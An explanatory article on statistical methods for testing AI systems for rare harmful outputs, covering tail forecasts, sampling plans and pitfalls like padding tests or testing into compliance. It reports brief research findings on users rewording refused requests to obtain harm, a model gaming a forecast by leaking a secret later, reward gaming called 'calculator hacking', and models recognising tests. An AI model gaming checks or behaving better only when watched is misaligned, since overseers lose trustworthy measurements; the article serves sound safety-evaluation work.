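A small example shows what the line implies. Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 has a harm probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. (Two points are enough to show the arithmetic, although the method uses ten.) As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, so making the query ten times rarer shrank the exponent from 5 to 4, or by a fifth. A straight line on the transformed scale means that every further factor of ten shrinks it by another fifth, to 3.2, 2.56 and so on:

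| How rare the query is | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.063% | 0.28% | 0.90% | 2.3% |
| Source | Test | Test | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast |

The worst query in a day of 10 million would then have a harm probability of about 2.3%. By the same line, about one query in 1.3 million would have a harm probability above 1%, well within a tail limit of one in 100,000. But extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the day's worst query would have been 7.8%.

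The first step takes the most computation. A query with a harm probability of 0.001% gives about three harmful outputs in 300,000, so even this rough a measurement of 1,000 queries would take 300 million outputs. The two-stage plan checks the same tail limit directly with about 30 million. The forecast is therefore only worth using if the tester can get the probabilities with less computation. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries once they are clearly not among the highest, or using importance sampling. In most of their experiments, they replaced the harm probability with something easier to calculate.

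### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit information about it. Jones and colleagues then calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with a specific harmful sentence, or would write a key word in that sentence after writing the words before it. A single pass through the model gives either probability exactly, without sampling.

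They compared their forecast with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| What they forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error of the line | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
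| Behavior frequency, key word | 100 to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts of worst-query risk were better than this, with 72% within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten.

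The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate makes a system look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline's error in forecasting behavior frequency rose from 3.3 with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Most of the extra queries are ordinary ones, and a curve fitted to them provides little information about the extremes.

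These averages treat an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size as equally bad. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily. The rule also stays finite when the estimate is zero, unlike a logarithmic error.

One smaller experiment came closer to what a safety tester would measure. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers for each of 10,000 queries, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. The average error for the worst query was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query. But 500 answers can't register a probability below 0.2%, so the experiment covers only fairly common harms, and it extends to only 10,000 queries.

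The experiments used Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two base models, all from 2024 and now several generations old. Jones and colleagues report that the deployments they studied were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The experiments did not check a 10,000-fold increase, such as going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million queries in a day.

### Kinds of query that the test lacks

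In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

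Of the three sources of error that Jones and colleagues identify, one is chance in which queries are in the test. On average this pushes the forecast up, because the method treats the highest score as less rare than it usually is, which makes the line rise too fast. That fits their finding that 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased method. Another source is that the true tail may curve, which makes the forecast too low if the tail bends upwards and too high if it bends downwards.

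The third and most dangerous source is a kind of query that may appear in deployment but not in the test. Suppose System C's safe queries had small, varied harm probabilities instead of zero. A test of 1,000 queries would contain none of the dangerous ones 99% of the time, so the line would be based only on safe ones. Yet a day's traffic would contain about 100 of the dangerous queries, which always produce harm. No method of drawing the line can account for them, because the test scores carry no information about them.

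The two sets of results probably differ because real users' queries are more varied than those in the earlier experiments. Each set of queries in those experiments came from one model following one instruction, so the test and deployment sets contained much the same kinds of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the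 password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. The result is promising for small models, but the training requires a large set of scored prompts of the relevant kinds, which a tester worried about an unknown kind of query doesn't have.

### Subset simulation

Another approach is to search for severe behaviour while tracking how rare it is. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with *subset simulation*. The method draws a batch of prompts, keeps the share that elicit the most severe behaviour, say a tenth, then generates a new batch that elicit behaviour at least that severe, and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth and 20 of the 100 prompts in the next batch reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

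Eshra and colleagues estimated how often prompts cause extremely long answers in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations and using only the models' replies. However, the prompts were strings of tokens chosen from another model's vocabulary by a mathematical formula, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that other model. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and are not deployment rates. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length, so it can't work from a judge that only labels outputs harmful or safe.

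### Whether past queries represent future ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and hope that historical queries are representative for many kinds of risk. OpenAI has tested this for average rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

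Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, which was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error and found that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in the tools available to the model, caused most of the error beyond that, so old queries were not the main cause.

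This is good evidence that past traffic can be used to estimate an average over future traffic, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to estimate the worst query. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the tail. Suppose someone publishes a trick that always produces a harmful output, and queries using it soon make up one in 5 million. They add only 2% of the permitted mean harm rate, too little for any test of the average to detect. But on 86% of days, at least one of that day's 10 million queries has a harm probability of 100%.

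A tester who can bound the shift can allow for it. If queries above any high score will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the tester should forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, that means reading the line at 100 million queries instead of 10 million, which raises the forecast from 2.3% to 4.9%. The factor of ten is hard to justify, though, because a new trick may have no counterpart in the test.

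### Users who reword their queries

The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt. In practice, someone who gets a refusal will often ask again in different words. Angell and colleagues measured how much wording matters by having another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. They then estimated each version's harm probability by importance sampling. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

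| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The tiny estimates are unreliable, because importance sampling can miss the main way the original model produces harm. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 of the requests by direct sampling, with 100 outputs each. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful output, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, but not all of it comes from wording alone, since one rewording of a request about disputing a credit card charge left out the user's stated aim of tricking the shop.

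Rewording a question can raise the chance of a harmful output far more than repeating it. Suppose one wording has a harm probability of 10% and 24 others have 0.001% each. Someone who asks one of the 24 safer wordings 25 times has a 0.025% chance of getting a harmful output, while someone who asks each of the 25 wordings once has about a 10% chance. A tail limit calculated with each wording as a separate query will not account for this difference unless the sample of traffic already includes the rewordings that persistent users try.

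Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to test a prediction for queries outside the sample. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most *τ*, the chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 10 of 2,300 evaluation queries are above 10%, there is a 35% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will be too. For 1,000 new queries, the chance is 99%. The predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set.

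That test was fairly easy, however, because the 25 rewordings of each request were split at random, so practically every request in the deployment set also had a rewording in the evaluation set. Keeping all the rewordings of a request in the same set would have made the test harder. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the evaluation set, as the fitted line is meant to do. If no evaluation query is above *τ*, the formula gives a probability of zero for any number of new queries.

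### Averaging the tail

A tail limit depends on how many queries are above a level, but not on how far above it they are. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, accounts for that distance by averaging over the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5% or 1%.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries for each of two systems. In System D, the worst ten queries each have a harm probability of 1%. In System E, nine of the worst ten have a harm probability of 0.5% and one has 5.5%. The other 990 queries are harmless in both systems.

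| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile: tenth-highest harm probability | 1% | 0.5% |
| Tail average: mean of the worst 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Maximum | 1% | 5.5% |

By the quantile System E is safer, by the maximum System D is, and by the tail average they are equal.

The share of cases to average has to suit the rarity of the harm. The usual choice is 5%, which is much too large for the running example:

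| Queries in the average | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 100% |

When all the harm falls inside the chosen share of worst queries, the tail average is the mean harm rate divided by that share. For B and C, averaging the worst 5% gives 0.00001/0.05, or 0.02%, which adds no information beyond the mean. Only the average over the smallest share distinguishes all three systems.

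The same arithmetic can be applied to the SHARP results, where 11 models ranked almost the same by the average of their worst 5% of prompts as by their overall average. Dividing the first average by the second shows how concentrated each model's harm was. The worst 5% of prompts account for about 53% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest overall average, and about 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest. For most of the other models, the share lies between these two and falls as the overall average rises. This suggests that tail measures matter most for models that do well on average.

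Tail averages are based on little data, though. The worst 5% of SHARP's 901 prompts is only 45. Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish 80% of model pairs with 95% confidence, and most of the unresolved pairs were neighbours in the ranking. They therefore recommend sorting models into risk tiers and treating those within a tier as interchangeable unless there is another reason to choose between them. They also took only one output per prompt, so they cannot tell a dangerous prompt from an unlucky answer.

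### The shape of the tail

Two systems with the same tail average can still differ in how fast the tail thins out. Extreme value theory describes this with a single number, the *tail-shape parameter* *ξ*. For scores above a high threshold *u*, the chance of exceeding it by more than *y* is approximately

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where *σ* sets the scale. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ and the tail thins out exponentially. A positive *ξ* means a heavier tail, and a negative one means that the scores have a ceiling. With *σ* = 1, the chance that a score above the threshold exceeds it by more than 5 is 0.7% if *ξ* is 0, about 8% if it is 0.5, and nil if it is −0.2.

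The straight line in the forecast amounts to assuming that *ξ* is zero for the transformed scores, and a great deal depends on it. These forecasts for the worst of 10 million queries all pass through the same two measurements as the earlier example, 0.001% for the one-in-100 query and 0.01% for the one-in-1,000 query:

| Tail shape *ξ* | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast harm probability | 0.06% | 2.3% | 99% |

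Ten scores are too few to show which column is right. The standard error of *ξ* is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√*k* for *k* scores above the threshold, or about 0.3 for ten scores when *ξ* is zero. The formula is meant for larger samples, so the uncertainty may well be greater. A forecast over four orders of magnitude therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape, and a tester should publish the range alongside the central figure.

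Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether tail shape reveals differences between models that the mean and the tail average miss. The study used up to 30,000 prompts for each of four open-weight models and an automated toxicity score. It found no such difference, but it came across three false ones:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change *ξ* by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
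- Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and many piled up just below it. The tails looked very heavy, with *ξ* around 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removed the ceiling, *ξ* was close to zero.
- When Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, one pair appeared to differ at one of them. The difference disappeared at the neighbouring thresholds.

Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in *ξ* takes at least 31,400 prompts per model, and a difference of 0.05 takes 125,600.

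The evidence for the negative result is weak because only one of the six pairs of models was similar enough in both mean and tail average to test the question. The difference in *ξ* for that pair was 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set, and Zhou's test would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time. But the false positives are a good reason not to put a limit on tail shape. A developer could pass or fail such a limit by changing the threshold or the scale of the scores, without changing the system.

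### Which measure to limit

A quantile is the right thing to limit when a query whose harm probability exceeds some level is unacceptable and the exact probability matters less. This is the same as the tail limit. Allowing at most one query in 100,000 to have a harm probability above 1% means limiting the one-in-100,000 quantile to at most 1%. A tester can check this limit by counting, without assuming anything about the shape of the tail. System C still passes a single limit of this kind, so a developer may want a second one at a higher level.

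A tail average suits a developer who cares how much harm the worst queries do in total, for instance because the people who send them tend to send them often. It rises when a bad query gets worse, while a quantile may not. However, the tester has to measure how dangerous each of the worst queries is, not just whether it exceeds a threshold, and one bad estimate can dominate the result. A tail average also lets a developer offset one terrible query by improving several less dangerous ones.

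The maximum matters most when a single success is enough, as for someone seeking instructions for a weapon. A limit on the maximum, like any unit limit, has to state the number of queries. If the tester can run that many queries, the limit is easy to apply. If the maximum has to be forecast from a fitted line, the forecast can be off by several orders of magnitude, which makes it a poor basis for passing a system, though a high forecast is still a good reason to investigate further.

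Forecasts can also help testers decide how to test. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was correct 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast after release, using the highest harm probabilities in live traffic. This shortens the extrapolation and includes new kinds of query as users send them.

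## Combining the checks into one pass or fail decision

To enforce both limits, a developer needs a single procedure that ends in a pass or a fail. The plan below does this for a mean limit of 1 in 100,000, and treats a query as dangerous if its harm probability is 1% or more:

1. Before drawing any queries, write down the version of the system, its settings, the definition of harm, the judge and all the numbers below.
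2. Draw 775,000 queries at random from the traffic log and take one output for each.
3. Have people review every output the judge flags. If they confirm more than 3 as harmful, the system fails.
4. Otherwise, run each query that gave a harmful output another 500 times, and review the flags again. If any query gives 2 or more further harmful outputs, the system fails.
5. If neither happens, the system passes.

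Step 4 adds at most 1,500 outputs. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the tester should divide both sample sizes by 0.8, which gives 969,000 queries and 625 retests.

### What the plan passes and fails

The two checks share the same first-stage outputs, so their pass probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Let *λ* be the expected number of harmful outputs in the first stage, and *r* the chance that 500 retests of a flagged query give at most one more. If all the harmful queries have the same harm probability, the system passes with probability

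$$P=\sum_{k=0}^{3} e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}\;r^k$$

Each term is the chance that the first stage flags exactly *k* queries and that all of them get through their retests.

The improved versions of Systems A and B both have a mean harm rate of 1 in a million, so *λ* is 0.775. For the improved System A, *r* is practically 1, and the four terms add up to a pass probability of 0.992. In the improved System B, one query in 10,000 has a harm probability of 1%. For those queries, *r* is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 500 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or 0.040. The first two terms are then 0.461 and 0.014, and the other two are close to 0. The system therefore passes 47.5% of the time, nearly always because the first stage found no harm.

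This short Python function does the calculation for any plan and any system of this kind:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom, poisson

def pass_prob(n, c, share, q, retests=500):
    r = binom.cdf(1, retests, q)
    return sum(poisson.pmf(k, n*share*q) * r**k for k in range(c + 1))

print(pass_prob(775_000, 3, 1, 1e-6), pass_prob(775_000, 3, 1e-4, 0.01))
```

A plan that misses the improved System B almost half the time is too weak if concentrated harm matters. Catching it 95% of the time requires an average of about 3.1 harmful outputs in the first stage, which takes about 3.1 million queries. The acceptance number then has to change too, because the improved System A would also produce about three harmful outputs in a sample that large, and would fail 38% of the time if the acceptance number stayed at 3. Allowing 22 harmful outputs in 3.14 million queries brings the consumer's risk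 of the mean check back to 5%.

| System | 775,000 queries, up to 3 harmful | 3.14 million queries, up to 22 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *Mean harm rate of 1 in 100,000* | | |
| A: every query at 0.001% | 5% | 5% |
| B: one query in 1,000 at 1% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| *Mean harm rate of 1 in a million* | | |
| Improved A: every query at 0.0001% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| One query in 1,000 at 0.1% | 93% | 75% |
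| Improved B: one query in 10,000 at 1% | 47.5% | 4.9% |
| One query in a million at 100% | 46% | 4.3% |

At Broadwater's price for short outputs, the larger plan costs about $265.

The last two rows are almost the same, although one system has 100 times as many dangerous queries as the other. The retest results depend on how much harm the dangerous queries cause in total, and hardly at all on how many there are. The larger plan has at least a 95% chance of failing any system whose dangerous queries cause 1 harmful output per million queries, which is 10 of the 100 harmful outputs a day that the developer tolerates.

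That is a slightly different standard from a tail limit of one dangerous query in 100,000. If exactly one query in 100,000 has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, the system passes the larger plan 74% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would take about 31 million queries. Many developers would do better to restate the tail limit as a limit on the harm that dangerous queries may cause, because they can check that with a tenth of the outputs.

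### A separate rule for severe harms

The smaller plan allows 3 harmful outputs, and all 3 could be working instructions for a poison. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule that any confirmed severe output, in either stage, fails the system.

US food regulators make the same distinction. Their limits on insect fragments and rodent hairs are mostly averages. But a single hard or sharp object 7 to 25 millimetres long makes ready-to-eat food adulterated, according to the FDA guidance reprinted in Food Safety Magazine's *Foreign Materials in Foods* (2016). An FDA board evaluated about 190 cases and found that objects shorter than 7 millimetres rarely cause serious injury, except in groups such as infants and the elderly. If the food is meant for those groups, FDA reviews shorter objects case by case.

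The severe rule will rarely fail a system that meets the severe limit. A system exactly at a limit of 1 in a billion has a 0.08% chance of giving a severe output in 775,000 queries. But a system 1,000 times worse than that limit still has a 46% chance of giving none. One severe output is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the system meets the limit.

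Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean outputs to shift the odds between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. But if the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, five failures in a row would be weaker evidence of safety than one failure in the first case. Developers who cite a failed attack should therefore also report how often the same attackers succeed against other systems, including both poorly defended and well-defended ones.

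### Several categories of harm

With ten categories of harm, each tested at a 5% producer's risk, a good system fails at least one test about 40% of the time if the results are independent.

The consumer's risk doesn't grow in this way as long as the system has to pass every test. A system exactly at the limit in one category passes that test 5% of the time, and the other nine tests can only lower its chance of passing overall. So only the producer's risk needs correcting, which takes larger samples with higher acceptance numbers. Suppose the limit in each of the ten categories is 1 in 100,000 and the system's harm rate in each is a tenth of that. With 775,000 outputs and an acceptance number of 3, the system fails at least one test 7.9% of the time. With 915,000 outputs and an acceptance number of 4, this falls to 2.5%. One set of outputs can serve all ten tests if the judge checks each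 output for every category.

The sample grows much more if the ten categories have to share a total limit of 1 in 100,000. Each category then has a limit of 1 in a million, which takes 7.75 million outputs to check.

Another solution, which requires less testing, is to count similar harms together. In the canned salmon standard that Codex Alimentarius uses as an example, a can is defective if it has foreign matter, a bad odour, an abnormal texture or too much discolouration, so all these faults share one acceptance number. Separate tests cover the form in which the fish is packed and the average weight. An AI developer could run one test for all mild harms and another for severe ones, and still publish the count for each category.

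A limit of 1 in 100,000 for each category would be hard to meet at present. Williams and colleagues used an automated judge to measure GPT-5.4's rates of nine categories of forbidden content in real ChatGPT traffic. The rates ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. GPT-5.4 would have failed all nine tests unless human reviewers rejected most of the judge's flags.

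Whether one failed category should fail the whole system depends on values as much as statistics. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often leave it unclear how to combine them. *AILuminate* adds an overall grade to its hazard grades for people deciding whether to release or buy a system. Failing one category of severe harm should fail the whole system, because a low rate of insults doesn't help someone harmed by a poison recipe. For mild harms, a developer could reasonably release a system that narrowly misses one limit, provided the developer had said beforehand when it would do so.

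A tester who wants to find every category above some rate, instead of just passing or failing the system, must divide the consumer's risk among the categories. Williams and colleagues did this when they looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had named. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 0.5% chance of missing each, or 5% in total. Assuming their audit would detect anything that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 responses, it should find every new kind with a rate of at least 2.9 per 100,000.

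### Stopping early

A test can always stop early to fail a system. Once reviewers confirm a fourth harmful output, the system will fail the smaller plan regardless of the remaining outputs, so stopping there saves money and leaves both risks unchanged.

Stopping early to pass a system makes a wrong pass more likely, because every extra look gives a bad system another chance. If the tester passes a system as soon as it meets any of the four fixed plans that allow zero, one, two or three harmful outputs, a system at the limit passes 10.8% of the time instead of 5%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) studies systems that check their own work repeatedly and release an answer once a test result seems good enough, and proves that a threshold that is valid for one look does not control the error over many.

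One remedy is to plan the stages in advance. Codex gives a two-stage plan that accepts 95% of lots with 1% bad items and 10% of lots with 5% bad items. The inspector tests 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is bad and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are bad, the inspector tests another 88 and accepts the lot if at most four of the 176 are bad. A lot with 1% bad items needs 106 tests on average, compared with 132 for the matching single-stage plan.

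Another remedy is a bound designed to hold at every sample size at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops when the observed rate plus a margin is below the limit. After *n* outputs, the margin is

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

where *δ* is the permitted error. This is practical for limits of several percent. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 5%, however, the tester would need about 36 billion clean outputs, because the margin takes no account of how little a count varies when harm is rare.

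A much older method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s, works better here. It compares two explanations of the results, a system at the limit and one ten times better. Each harmful output is ten times as likely under the first, and each safe output is very slightly more likely under the second. The tester passes the system once the results favour the better one by 20 to 1, which happens when

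$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20 + k\ln 10}{0.000009} \approx 333{,}000 + 256{,}000\,k$$

for *k* harmful outputs. However often the tester looks, a system at the limit has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever getting there. If a fourth harmful output also ends the test with a fail, the improved System A passes 98.4% of the time and needs about 430,000 outputs on average instead of 775,000.

Using fewer queries weakens the tail check. With fewer first-stage queries, the test has fewer chances to flag a dangerous one, and the improved System B passes 72% of the time instead of 47.5%. A tester who cares about concentrated harm should stop early only when the decision is to fail the system.

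### Adding harmless queries

A system with a mean harm rate of 2 in 100,000, twice the limit, passes the mean check in the smaller plan about once in 7,000 tests. Replacing nine-tenths of the test queries with simple arithmetic raises its pass rate to 93% without making its users any safer. The same dilution can happen by accident, for example if an app starts sending automatic test messages that the log records as ordinary queries.

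Padding a test in this way is like mixing adulterated food with other food, which US rules forbid. The regulations (eCFR) let a manufacturer treat adulterated food before mixing it, if the treatment is proven to work or the food is re-examined and found to be no longer adulterated. The equivalent for an AI developer is to repair the system and retest it on the original mix of queries. The regulations also require manufacturers to keep defects as low as is currently feasible, and FDA warns that staying just below a published limit is not enough.

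The plan should state in advance which log the queries come from, which dates it covers and which entries the tester will leave out. The developer should also publish the estimated number of harmful outputs per day alongside the rate, because padding the log with harmless queries lowers the rate but not the number.

Excluding conversations from a sample needs as much care as adding them. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations but left out several kinds, including temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained. If attached files made harm more likely, a system could pass the test on the remaining traffic and still exceed the limit across all traffic.

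### Testing until something passes

A system at the mean limit has a 5% chance of passing the mean check. If it is tested ten times with fresh samples, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

FDA inspectors found drug manufacturers that repeated a failed laboratory test until it passed and then ignored the failures, a practice that FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls "testing into compliance". Under the guidance, firms should fix the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. They may replace a failing result with a retest only if they can identify an error in the original test. The same rules carry over to AI testing. A tester can discard the first run's result after discovering that it used the wrong system prompt, but not merely because they suspect bad luck.

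FDA also warns against using an average to turn a failure into a pass. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of its stated dose, results of 89%, 90% and 91% have a passing average of 90%, but the two retests tend to confirm that the first, failing result was right.

The guidance leaves some room for judgement. In one example, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a firm might release the batch after a full investigation finds nothing wrong. This is reasonable because the assay is so precise that the first result looks like an anomaly. Counts of rare harms are much noisier. If one sample contains five harmful outputs and the next contains one, both are ordinary results for a system that averages three per sample, so the second gives no reason to discard the first.

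A developer who wants to allow for a second attempt can set the consumer's risk at 2.5% for each test, which keeps the total just under 5%. With an acceptance number of 3, each test then needs 877,000 outputs instead of 775,000.

Testing many versions of a system and releasing one that passes has the same flaw. If 20 versions are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses *fixed-sequence testing* to avoid this problem when choosing settings for cutting a model's reasoning short. The tester orders the versions from most to least cautious before seeing any results, tests each at the same 5% level and stops at the first failure. The tester can approve an unsafe version only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The method needs no extra outputs,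 but one unlucky failure early in the sequence rules out every later version.

An outside tester can also repeat the developer's test, but the repeat will sometimes contradict even an honest developer's result. Codex calculates that the chance of passing one test and then failing an identical one is highest, at 25%, when the chance of passing each test is 50%. With the smaller plan, the improved System B has almost exactly that 50% chance of passing.

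### Fixing only the known failures

About 775 of the 775,000 queries used to test the original System B are dangerous. Suppose the developer reruns the sample until each of these has produced a harmful output, then blocks them all. If those exact queries are rare in traffic, users face the same mean harm rate as before, 1 in 100,000. The system now always passes on the old sample, but it still passes on a fresh one only 0.06% of the time.

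Real data also suggest that past failures are a poor guide to overall rates. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's benchmark of difficult past conversations predicted which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common with each new GPT-5 model. Of the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the benchmark predicted the direction correctly in 7, while replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model did so in 12.

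Sexual content was the only category that both methods got wrong. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have reported an improvement, though this doesn't show that OpenAI tuned the model to the benchmark.

The safeguard is to draw a new sample for each test after the developer has frozen the version to be tested, and to hide the queries from the developer until the result is final. Old failures are still useful for checking that a repair has lasted, but they shouldn't count towards the pass.

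Sampling from real traffic also helps because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2's conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests and wrongly labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. For replayed conversations, the share labelled as tests and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

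### Checks after release

After release, the developer can run the same count on live outputs. The judge and its instructions should stay the same as before release, because a stricter judge would make the system look worse. Williams and colleagues kept theirs fixed and compared their forecasts with traffic from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. A single comparison isn't enough, because they found that for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation.

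Suppose the developer checks 775,000 random live outputs each week and retests the system if 4 or more are harmful. A system at the limit has a 95% chance of triggering a retest within a week. But the improved System A, which is well within the limit, has a 35% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the trigger to 5 cuts this to 6%, and a system at the limit still has a 99% chance of triggering a retest within two weeks. The retest should use a fresh sample, since the developer singled out that week's sample for its high number of harmful outputs.

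Complaints can reveal concentrated harm with little testing, because they draw on all 10 million daily queries. The improved System B gives about 10 harmful outputs a day. If users report one in 20 of them, the developer receives a genuine report every two days on average, and 500 reruns of the reported query give 2 or more harmful outputs 96% of the time. Two or more should trigger a full retest. But people who wanted the harmful output won't report it, so the developer also has to rerun the queries flagged in the weekly sample.

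Any confirmed severe output should also trigger a retest. So should a change to the model, system prompt, filters, tools or default settings, because the test result applies only to the version tested.

Traffic can also change while the system stays the same. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, outside tools and seasonal habits as possible causes. Suppose 1% of traffic is risky and accounts for 90% of the harm, and the mean harm rate is 0.6 in 100,000. If the risky share doubles to 2%, the rate rises to about 1.1 in 100,000, which is over the limit. Developers can track the risky share daily with a classifier, recalculate the mean harm rate and retest when that rate approaches the limit.

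The developer should decide before release what happens to the system during a retest, such as whether to restore the previous version. If the retest fails, the developer also needs to check other products that share the same model or filter. The FDA similarly requires drug makers to extend the investigation of a failed batch to any others that may be affected, including those already sold.
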